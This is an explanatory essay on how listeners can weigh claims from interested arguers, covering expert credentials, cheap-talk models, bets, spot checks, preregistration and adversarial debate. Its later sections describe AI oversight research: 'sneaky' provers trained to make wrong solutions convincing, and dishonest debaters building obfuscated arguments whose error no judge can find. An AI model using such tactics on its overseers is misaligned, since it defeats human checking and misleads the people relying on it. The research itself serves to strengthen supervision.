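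Coady defends siding with the majority of experts, but only with qualifications, and he accepts that it is often a bad idea. A listener who counts experts needs to know roughly how they came to agree. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

### Credentials

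Goldman treats degrees and licences as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are confirming that the holder knows the methods and facts they consider basic. A medical degree is good evidence that someone is not a complete impostor, since few impostors have one. But if a whole profession is mistaken about something, its examiners will pass candidates who share the mistake, as when astrologers award a diploma in astrology.

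Credentials also help least when two experts disagree, which is the case Goldman cares about most. If both are professors with similar degrees, the one who is wrong is as likely to have a degree as the one who is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the degrees are no evidence of who is right.

### Interests and biases

When only one of two experts has a reason to lie, the listener should trust the other more. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

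Suppose that both groups of analyses covered similar drugs, the non-profit ones were always right, and the companies' analyses never criticised a good drug. Then 38 drugs in every hundred were poor value, and the companies' analyses failed to say so for 33 of them. Company analyses would therefore not criticise 87% of poor drugs and 100% of good ones, so a lack of criticism would be only 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a poor one. The true ratio may be higher, because companies may pay mainly for analyses of drugs they have good reason to expect will do well. If a company's analysis does criticise its own drug, that is much stronger evidence that the drug is poor value.

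An expert's conflict of interest is often one of the easier things for a listener to discover. Knowing about it is less help in choosing between two experts when both have one. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate their results to outsiders, so a listener who asks a third researcher in the field may hear the same exaggeration.

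### How much costless talk can convey

An arguer with a stake in the outcome may still tell the listener something useful. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. Economists call this *cheap talk* when the sender can make one claim as easily as another. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

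An example adapted from Columbia University lecture slides shows why. Suppose a roof needs between £0 and £10,000 of repairs, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the roof needs. The builder knows that amount but would like her to spend £1,000 more, and both mind spending too little as much as spending too much. If she believed exact figures, he would add £1,000 to them. If she then started subtracting £1,000, he would add £2,000, and soon she could learn nothing from his figures.

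But she can believe him if he says only whether the job is "small" (under £3,000) or "large" (over £3,000). She then spends the average for that range, which is £1,500 for a small job and £6,500 for a large one. If the roof needs exactly £3,000 of work, the builder would like her to spend £4,000, which is £2,500 away from both amounts, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers the £1,500 if the roof needs less work than that and the £6,500 if it needs more, so it suits him to tell the truth in both cases.

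The further his interests are from hers, the fewer ranges he can credibly distinguish:

| How much more the builder wants her to spend | Most ranges he can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| £100 | 7 |
| £500 | 3 |
| £1,000 | 2 |
| £2,000 | 2 |
| £2,500 or more | 1 |

If there is only one range, she learns nothing from him and should spend £5,000 whatever he says. At £2,000 he can still distinguish two ranges, but he calls every job over £1,000 "large", so she learns very little.

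These figures are the best the two can achieve, and they could do worse because she might ignore him anyway. The figures also apply only if she knows how much he wants her to overspend. A listener who doesn't know what the arguer wants cannot tell how vague to expect him to be.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this model describes the extremes. People whose interests are the same can simply tell each other what they know. But if an employer asks job applicants whether they are good workers, they will all say yes, so a good applicant has to give something up to be believed.

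### Making it expensive to be wrong

Sobel and Crawford's sender can lie without penalty, while the sellers with unforgeable certificates can stay silent but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers the cases in between, where lying is possible but carries a penalty, which is closer to most people's situation.

A penalty works if the arguer expects to lose more by lying than he gains:

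lying pays if gain from the lie > chance of discovery × loss if discovered

Suppose a salesman gains £500 from a lie and faces a £2,000 fine if someone finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, his expected fine is only £200, so lying is still profitable. The fine would deter him only if the chance exceeded 25%. A listener who hears that false advertising is illegal should ask how often false advertisers get caught.

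Reputation works by the same rule, with lost business in place of the fine. A mechanic who expects to make £2,000 from a regular customer over the years, and has a 30% chance of losing her if he invents a fault, expects to lose £600 by lying. He won't do it to gain £300. But he might lie to a tourist for that amount, because he has no future business with the tourist to lose.

Whether a warranty separates good sellers from bad ones depends on how much extra buyers will pay for it. If a good machine has a 5% chance of needing a £400 repair and a bad one has a 60% chance, a promise to pay for the repair costs the seller of the good machine £20 on average and the seller of the bad one £240. If the promise lets each seller charge £100 more, only the seller of the good machine profits from it.

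### What an arguer's bet reveals

A bet lets an arguer put a cost on being wrong about almost any claim that someone will eventually settle. Suppose he agrees to lose £90 if the claim is false and win £10 if it is true. If he is 95% confident, he expects to gain £5 on average. If he is 80% confident, he expects to lose £10. In general, and if he cares only about the money at stake in the bet, he should accept only when

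his probability for the claim > stake ÷ (stake + winnings)

which here is 90%. By accepting, he shows that he believes the claim at least that strongly. Simply saying "I'm 90% sure" would have cost him nothing.

This fails if he has something else to gain. Suppose he also earns a £50 commission if the listener believes him and buys. The bet is then worth taking if he is more than 40% confident. With a £90 commission, he would break even on a claim he knew was false. The listener can fix this by raising the stakes. If the arguer must risk £5,000 to win about £556, the £50 commission lowers the confidence he needs only from 90% to 89%.

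Raising the stakes creates a different problem, because some people can afford to lose more than others. A billionaire can lose £5,000 without noticing and may consider it cheap advertising. Someone with £6,000 in savings may sensibly refuse the bet even if he is 95% confident. So a rich arguer's acceptance may be very weak evidence that he believes the claim, and a poor arguer's refusal is not good evidence that he doubts it.

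Bets are no use for claims that nobody will ever settle. A follower of Velikovsky could safely offer any odds on what happened in the Bronze Age if he thought no judge would rule against him. A bet on what a drug will do to patients in forty years has nearly the same problem, since the arguer may be dead or bankrupt by then.

Even a perfectly designed bet shows only what the arguer believes. If the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had accepted the £90 bet whenever they felt at least 90% sure of an answer, they would have lost an average of £35 per bet, because 45% of those answers were wrong. A listener who saw a participant accept would have learned that the participant was confident, but would still need to know how often that participant was right when he felt that way.

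### When a listener can read a track record

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence, although judging it seems to require knowledge the novice lacks. He answers that a statement only experts can assess at one time can be easy for anyone to check later. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

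A listener should still ask how often someone without the knowledge would have done as well. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will probably get all ten right, and the listener may hear only about that person. Goldman points out that many expert achievements, such as choosing the right drug from tens of thousands or landing a spacecraft on the Moon, are far harder to reach by guessing. He also says that a treated car or patient should recover faster than an untreated one. This comparison matters more for patients because colds, unlike broken gearboxes, go away without treatment, so a healer whose patients all recover from colds has the same record as someone who does nothing.

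An expert's good record can support trust in other people. The people she trained probably know much of what she knows, and she can say which of her colleagues are competent. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, extends this to whole fields. He can't judge an aeronautical engineer's work, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the profession and its licences. He can't judge particle physics either, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

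Some fields may have no such test and no connection to a field that has one. Nguyen calls these *cognitive islands*, and suggests that morality and art appreciation are probably among them. A person who needs moral advice has to use his own moral sense to choose an adviser. Someone whose moral sense is fairly good may choose well and improve. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, and will then use his worsened judgement to choose the next one. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and thinks it can trap even people trying hard to find the truth.

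Other fields are only partly cut off from outside checks, and Nguyen suggests calling them *cognitive swamps*. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the experts were doing, and a test came too late for most people who needed it.

Goldman admits that listeners often cannot get a track record even where one exists. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to investigate how often each expert witness has been right. Some recent writers are more pessimistic. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to decide between experts who disagree, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) recommends giving up Goldman's problem altogether. Their doubts are most persuasive about disputes between two qualified specialists, and less so when a listener only has to tell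 a working mechanic from someone who has never mended a car.

A track record is useful only if the listener can observe how things turned out, or hear it from someone who can, as participants did when Jones and colleagues gave them feedback. The listener also needs to know about the failures. A fund manager who has closed his ten worst funds can show an excellent record for the remaining two.

An arguer's track record should come from the same field as the new claim and from questions of similar difficulty. A surgeon's thousand successful operations are good evidence that her next one will succeed, weaker evidence that she is right about whether a patient needs an operation, and hardly any evidence that she is right about nutrition.

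An arguer's record is also a reliable guide only if his incentives are the same as before. An adviser who has given honest advice about small sums for ten years may have done so to keep his clients. If he could now make more from one dishonest sale than from those clients over the rest of his career, his record no longer shows what he will do.

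## Asking for arguments that can be partly checked

A listener can often check a small part of what an arguer says, even without knowing anything about the arguer's record. An employer can phone one of an applicant's former managers, and a judge can question one of two witnesses closely. How much this helps depends on whether the listener decides beforehand what counts as a good argument.

### Deciding in advance what will count

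In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) look for the rule that leads such a listener to make the fewest mistakes. To adapt one of their examples, suppose an arguer claims that most of a five-member committee support a plan. Each member is equally likely to support or oppose it, so the claim has a 50% chance of being true. The arguer knows all five members' views but has time to prove only two of them.

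If the listener accepts any two supporters, the arguer will convince her whenever the claim is true, but also whenever exactly two members support the plan. Ten of the 32 equally likely combinations of views have exactly two supporters, so she makes a mistake 31% of the time.

She does much better with a stricter rule. The members are Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, and she announces she will accept only two women or two men. If three or more members support the plan, at least two of them must be the same sex, so an arguer with a true claim can always meet the rule. If exactly two support it, they are the same sex in only four of the ten cases. Her mistakes fall to 4 in 32, or 12.5%, and the likelihood ratio of an argument she accepts rises from 1.6 to 4.

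Although the sex of the members has nothing to do with the plan, the rule works because it takes arguments away from people with false claims while leaving at least one for everybody with a true claim. The rule also has to come before the argument. Otherwise, the arguer could say afterwards that his two supporters' views mattered most because they were the longest-serving members, the best informed, or whatever else happened to fit.

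### Why some mistakes are unavoidable

No rule for this committee can be wrong in fewer than 4 of the 32 cases. Suppose Alice, Beth and Dan support the plan and the others don't. The claim is true, and the arguer can show the listener Alice and Beth, Alice and Dan, or Beth and Dan. But if only Alice and Beth support the plan, the arguer can still show her that pair, and the same goes for the other two pairs. So she must either reject the true claim or accept at least one of three false ones.

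She faces this choice for each of the ten combinations with exactly three supporters. Wrongly rejecting one of them settles only that combination, while wrongly accepting a pair such as Alice and Beth settles three, because the third supporter could be any of the other three members. Three mistakes can therefore settle at most nine of the ten, so she has to make at least four. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that she gains nothing by deciding at random whether to accept an argument.

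They call the general result the *L-principle*. When people with false claims can copy every argument that someone with a true claim could make, the listener's chances of rejecting the true claim and of accepting each false one add up to at least 100%. She can choose which mistake to make, but to avoid both she needs evidence that the people with false claims can't produce.

### Allowing for the arguer's choice of evidence

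An earlier paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), includes a case where the evidence comes in degrees. Suppose an applicant has had two jobs. His rank in each was between 0% (the worst worker) and 100% (the best), with every rank equally likely and the two ranks unrelated. An employer wants to hire him if his ranks average at least 50%, but she has time to phone only one manager.

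| The employer's rule | Good applicants hired | Bad applicants hired | Likelihood ratio | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the job, and he must have ranked above 50% | 75% | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| He picks the job, and must have ranked above 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| He picks the job, and must have ranked above 67% | 89% | 22% | 4 | 17% |

Letting the applicant choose which job the employer checks helps her only if she also raises the standard, because he will choose the job he did better. Even an above-average rank of 60% there is too low, because his other rank must be below 60% and has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the 40% he needs. If his better rank is 80%, the other needs to reach only 20%, and there is a 75% chance that it does. The chance passes 50% when the better rank passes two thirds, so the employer has no reason to abandon her rule once he has named a job.

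Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when a listener faces a yes-or-no decision with a finite number of possibilities, her best rule is one she still has good reason to follow after hearing the argument, provided that arguers respond to the rule in a suitable way. This result can fail if she has three options.

A rule fixed in advance can also be more generous than case-by-case judgement. In another of their examples, a television producer wants a guest with strong political views. Of the possible guests, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can sound like either, and 30% know nothing and can only stay silent. When someone sounds like a hawk, she may reason that he is either a hawk or a pretender, so the chance that he is real is 40%. If she therefore rejects everyone, she is wrong 40% of the time. If she accepted everyone who expresses strong views, she would be wrong only 30%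 of the time. She counted each pretender twice, as a possible false hawk and as a possible false dove. If half of the pretenders pose as hawks, someone who sounds like a hawk has a 57% chance of being one.

### Keeping the arguer guessing

When the listener chooses what to check, it can help if the arguer can't predict her choice. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other about the day of a robbery, and the judge has time to check only one witness's testimony. Each witness is equally likely to have named any of five days, so there is a 20% chance that they agree, and that chance is still 20% after the judge learns what one of them said.

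The judge can still make use of the lawyer by asking him which day each witness named, then tossing a coin to decide which witness to investigate. If the witnesses agree, he has to lie about at least one of them, and she catches him half the time. She is therefore wrong in 10% of cases. If he knew which witness she would check, he could tell the truth about that one and lie about the other. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that the best rule without a random choice would make her wrong in 16% of cases.

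They also show that a listener who can check only one of two facts never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. If she rejects every claim, she is wrong as often as claims are true. If she checks one fact at random, she is wrong at most half as often as claims are false. When a third of claims are true, either policy can make her wrong a third of the time. With any other share, one of the two policies does better than that.

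### Spot checks on a long argument

Random checks work less well on a long argument. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, checking five at random finds the false step only 5% of the time. The listener would have to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. The table shows how much she learns from five checks that find nothing wrong, assuming she first gave the claim a 20% chance of being true and that the argument for a true claim would have no false steps.

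| False steps out of 100 | Chance that five random checks find one | Likelihood ratio if they find none | Belief if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 10 | 42% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 20 | 68% | 3.1 | 44% |
| 50 | 97% | 36 | 90% |

Spot checks are useful against an arguer who makes things up freely. In one experiment by Costello and colleagues, about 23% of a chatbot's claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it debunked one. If every conversation had those rates, checking five random claims would turn up a false one 73% of the time when the chatbot was promoting and 21% when it was debunking. But an arguer who misleads using only true statements would pass every check.

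A spot check may also deter an arguer who knows which step is false. But if the chance of discovery is 5%, lying is still worthwhile on average unless getting caught would lose him more than 20 times what he hopes to gain.

### Proofs that make errors spread

Computer scientists have found ways to make a few random checks almost as good as checking everything. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described *interactive proofs*, in which a listener asks unpredictable questions of an arguer who may be lying.

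In a popular example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, but his friend claims they are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If she can see a difference, she will always be right. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If he initially gave her claim a 20% chance, ten correct answers should make him over 99% confident that she can tell the balls apart, though he still can't see colours. However, she might be relying on a scratch rather than a difference in colour.

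Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a listener with a modest computer can use a suitable series of random questions to check claims that would take the computer impossibly long to work out. One example is a claim about which player can force a win from a given position in the game of Hex on an enormous board.

The questions work because the arguer has to express the claim in a form where one error changes almost everything. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and a similar limit applies to more complicated curves. For any list of 100 numbers, exactly one polynomial curve of degree 99 or less passes through all of them in order. If a second list differs in a single number, its curve can meet the first in at most 99 places. Comparing the lists at one random position would reveal the difference 1% of the time, while comparing the curves at a random one of a million places would reveal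 it at least 99.99% of the time.

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* apply the same idea to written arguments. By 1992 several groups of researchers had shown that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a reader can check by looking at a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The numbers in this longer form should lie on a particular kind of curve, and some of the checks test whether they do, because a cheat may write down numbers that don't. The reader always accepts a correct proof, and has at least a one-in-two chance of rejecting any supposed proof of a false statement. Twenty separate checks reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

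Ordinary arguments don't have this structure. If one step of a 100-step case for a new tax is wrong, the other 99 read the same as if it were right. To spread the error, someone would first have to write all the premises and rules of inference in a formal language, as Hales and colleagues did for the Kepler conjecture. Even then, the checks would show only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a premise about how people respond to taxes could still be false.

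Good questioning can produce a weak version of the same effect. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and one names a mastic tree and the other an oak. They could easily agree on the main story in advance, but they couldn't prepare for every detail he might ask about. This works only on claims with many details that honest witnesses would remember.

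### Committing before the facts are known

A listener who can't question the arguer closely may be able to ask for a commitment made before anyone knew the facts, such as a preregistered study. When the drug company showed a doctor the best of its 20 studies, the good result had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, because a useless drug has a 64% chance of producing at least one good study out of 20. If the company had named one study in a public register before running any of them, a good result in that study would have had the full ratio of 16, even if the published paper were identical, because a useless drug has only a 5% chance of succeeding in the named study.

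Preregistration leads the doctor to believe fewer false claims but also to miss some true ones. A drug that works has a 20% chance of failing in the named study, and the company can no longer make up for that with successes in other studies.

The commitment has to cover everything the company could otherwise choose later. If it registers a study but leaves open which of ten unrelated measures of health it will report, a useless drug has a 40% chance of appearing to improve at least one of them by luck. If it registers 20 studies separately and advertises the one that succeeded, the ratio is 1.6 again, unless the doctor looks up the other 19.

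Dated predictions work the same way. The entrepreneur's friend had already seen the results when he picked the moment everything supposedly changed. If he had named that moment before the first company opened, the investor could have used the full ratio of 5 instead of 2.3.

A correct prediction is weak evidence if the arguer made many others and hid them. Someone can appear to have foreseen three yes-or-no events by sealing the eight possible combinations in eight envelopes and later opening the right one. The wording also has to be clear enough that the prediction could turn out to be wrong. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery as a jumble of letters, so that he could later prove he had made it first. He meant that Saturn seemed to consist of three bodies, but the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, which nobody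 saw until 1877, so the same letters could have passed for a prediction of them.

### Training models to write arguments that a weaker reader can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model's arguments easier to check by training it against a weaker model. They used school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the *verifier*, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that did so. Before each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers so that it learned to catch tricks that had fooled it before.

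OpenAI's *Prover verifier games improve legibility* also describes a prover trained only to get the right answer. It solved many more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained prover as on those from a less trained one.

Training against the verifier avoided this. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the original, untrained model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round as the mistakes became subtler, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The training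 therefore made honest arguments clearer and dishonest ones harder to detect, and the experiment did not measure the net effect on a listener who doesn't know which kind they are getting.

The verifier also had to be the right size. Training was unstable with a verifier that used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the results instead.

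Training the helpful prover to be clear lowered its accuracy to about 60%, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for right answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check while keeping the same answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained by a version of the older method got only 22.3%.

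The solver's answer was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator keeps the answer even then. To stop the translator from making wrong answers look good, Kim and Lee penalised it when it convinced the verifier of one. They used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the most accurate are not always the easiest for weaker readers to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave much weaker models parts of 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 such models, and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to them (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a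 model can be both accurate and easy to follow. The study tested only reasoning that had led to a right answer, which limits its use to a listener worried about false claims. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that their measure predicts how well weaker models can verify reasoning in maths and logic, but less so for questions that depend on facts.

### How the prospect of a check changes what people say

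Being able to check an argument with little effort may not keep the arguer honest, as Felgenhauer (2017) shows in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*. Suppose a patient thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working and will take it if she becomes at least 75% confident. A salesman can design any test of the treatment, but he runs only one and has to report the result. The patient hears the result without any effort, and with a little effort she can read the details to find out how good the test was.

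If the salesman expects her to read the details, his best plan is a test that always gives a good result when the treatment works and does so a third of the time when it doesn't. A good result has a ratio of 3 and raises her confidence that the treatment works to exactly 75%, where she is no better off taking it than refusing it. Reading the details therefore gains her nothing, and she won't bother. But if she doesn't read them, he will use a worthless test that gives a good result whether or not the treatment works. She can predict this too, so she ignores whatever he says. He can't persuade her even if the treatment works, however little effort checking takes.

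The patient's difficulty is that she can't credibly threaten to reject a test that only just persuades her. Felgenhauer finds that persuasion becomes possible again if outside rules force the salesman to choose among highly informative tests. The patient would have a similar advantage if she could commit in advance to reading the details and requiring 90% confidence, because any test that met her standard would leave her better off than no test.

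Oddly, persuasion can also work if the salesman can run several tests in secret and hide the bad results, as long as testing and checking are both easy enough. If the patient reads the details and finds an unexpectedly weak test, she can reasonably suspect that he ran a better one and didn't like the result. This gives her a reason to reject weak tests, which gives him a reason to run a good one. In the outcome that suits the salesman best, he starts with an informative test and sometimes falls back on an empty one if it fails, while she reads the details only some of the time. Real and empty arguments both persist, because if he never used empty ones, she would have no reason to check.

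An arguer who fears being checked can also say less. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) consider a speaker addressing a large audience whose members can each make the effort to find out the truth. They claim that when checking becomes easier, the speaker does best to make his public message vaguer, since bold claims invite scrutiny. This is plausible, but their model does not clearly establish it. By their formula, the speaker does best when everyone knows the truth for certain, which would be a reason to tell them everything.

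Sellers who say that a pill "supports healthy joints" give a listener little to check. She can ask how much less pain the average user should feel after three months, and decide in advance to give no weight to an answer without a number.

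## Whether hearing an opponent helps

A listener who spot-checks a long argument will probably miss a single false step. Someone who knows the subject and wants the argument to fail could tell her which step to check. Courts rely on opponents to point out false steps when they let each side answer the other, and some AI researchers hope to use the same method to supervise systems that have more knowledge than their users.

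Hearing an opponent helps only if each arguer is willing and able to expose the other's errors, exposing an error is easier than hiding one, and the listener recognises an error when someone points it out.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and the arguer could make a convincing case for it whether or not it is true. An opponent has an 80% chance of raising an objection she finds convincing if the claim is false, and a 10% chance if it is true. If he raises no convincing objection, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is 90/20, or 4.5, and she should raise her estimate to 53%. If he does raise one, she should lower it to 3%. But if the opponent is so skilled that he can also raise convincing objections to 60% of true claims, the absence of a convincing objection should raise her estimate to only 33%, and a convincing objection should lower it to only 16%.

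### When rivals bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between people with something to gain brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the facts are verifiable, so an arguer can hide facts but not invent them. A sophisticated listener who knows what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume that whatever a party withholds would hurt its case. A listener who does not make this assumption does need competition, which is not always enough but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

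Suppose a seller holds a certificate stating a product's quality, from 1 to 10. A credulous buyer who hears nothing assumes a quality of 5.5, so a seller whose product is a 3 benefits from staying silent. If a rival who wants the buyer to think badly of the product also has a copy of the certificate, the seller will show any certificate for a 6 or more, and the rival will show any for a 5 or less. The buyer then learns the quality every time without reasoning about anyone's motives.

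Hearing from a seller's rival is not enough if both want the same thing. Two companies may compete over whose painkiller is better, but if both drugs damage the liver, neither gains by saying so. Milgrom and Roberts find that in such cases the listener needs competing sources and must also be suspicious of what they leave out. Rivals may also collude. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that a decision-maker does well to consult advisers with conflicting interests one after another and in public, because this gets the information out efficiently and resists collusion. Advisers who want similar things can sometimes agree beforehand on what to say.

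The buyer must still be able to recognise a fake certificate, or the seller and the rival could each show her a different number.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. The researcher Beth Barnes gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021) in which two models each propose a destination to a traveller and criticise the other's choice. The traveller can't compare the two cities in every respect, but if one model says that the other's plan depends on a train that doesn't run on Sundays, the traveller can check the timetable.

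A debate can also shrink a very large question to a small one. Suppose an arguer says that 1,024 receipts add up to £61,300, and his opponent says £60,300. The judge has time to add two numbers at a time and to look at one receipt. A short debate would go like this:

- The judge asks both for the total of the first 512 receipts and the total of the last 512. The arguer says £30,100 and £31,200. The opponent says £30,100 and £30,200.
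- The judge checks that each pair adds up to the total its author claimed. The two sides now disagree only about the last 512 receipts, so she asks both to split those in the same way.
- After ten rounds, they disagree about a single receipt. The arguer says it is for £1,040 and the opponent says £40. The judge looks at it.

The debate exposes the error every time because the opponent knows which half to pursue, whereas picking a receipt at random would have found it about once in a thousand tries.

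Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, debate could let a judge with modest computing power settle questions she could never work through herself, including all those that interactive proofs can settle. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always knows which half contains the error. The researchers also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier, acting as the judge, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

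### An error that nobody can find

An opponent may know that the total is wrong without knowing why. Suppose he has seen a bank statement that gives the true total, but neither he nor the arguer has found the typing error in the arguer's list. If the judge asks which half of the list is wrong, the opponent can only guess.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often deliberately make a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the error. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and at least one step is wrong, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

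Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater uses a test that, like Lucas's, detects composite numbers without finding any factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims the number is prime. He picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X, and none beyond X except itself. At least one of those statements is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, he could factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake, though he can't say where.

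Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is far harder than checking a proof about a test. They also give a recipe from logic that works for any false claim F. Pick some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that nobody in the room can settle. Then assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

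If A is false, the first assertion is wrong and the second is right, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the first is right and the second is wrong. So exactly one of the two is false, and the opponent can't tell which without working out whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with two more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one of them is false.

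If the judge checks one of these at random, it will be fine 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% of the time in a correct argument. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.001, so the judge learns almost nothing from finding that it is fine.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and trains on circular tracks, in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew little physics. They had already found ways to stop several other tricks. When a debater used true statements to give a misleading impression, the opponent could make that impression the subject of the next round. When a debater used a vague word and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point, much as Daniel questioned the two elders separately. None of these methods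 helped against obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano could construct for every physics question they were studying.

Honest arguments had much the same structure. In one, the debaters had made around 30 statements before the argument was half finished, and on the statement they disagreed about most, one was roughly 100% confident and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

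A reader of their report suggested making both debaters write out their whole argument first, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Another reader suggested debating whether the argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes worried that an expert may suspect an argument because, after solving hundreds of problems, he feels that the approach is messy, and he can't prove that to a layman.

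### Estimating the steps instead of finding the error

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to say which step is false. One debater, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

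In the example from logic, the estimator can say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that F would be false even if A were true. To win, the prover has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. But she chose A because nobody could settle it, so she can't give a better estimate than 50% either.

The guarantee assumes *stability*, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 correct steps, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any judge to notice. But if errors in the steps are independent, the estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 1,000 are correct. A true claim can therefore lose if every argument for it is this sensitive to small errors.

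In effect, the protocol gives up some completeness to protect soundness. A case based on twenty independent witnesses is stable because it would still hold if two of them were mistaken, whereas a long proof in which every lemma is essential is not stable. Nobody knows how many important true claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, and that the judge is reliable about the small claims at the end.

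### Early experiments with readers and hidden texts

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long passages that they had not read in full. Writers who knew the passage made the best case they could for a right answer and for a wrong one. Reading both arguments did not make people more accurate, even with a second round in which each side replied to the other, but reading selected extracts from the passage did.

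Judges did better with longer debates. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue over a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the judges' choice had a likelihood ratio of about 5 after a debate and 3 after a consultancy.

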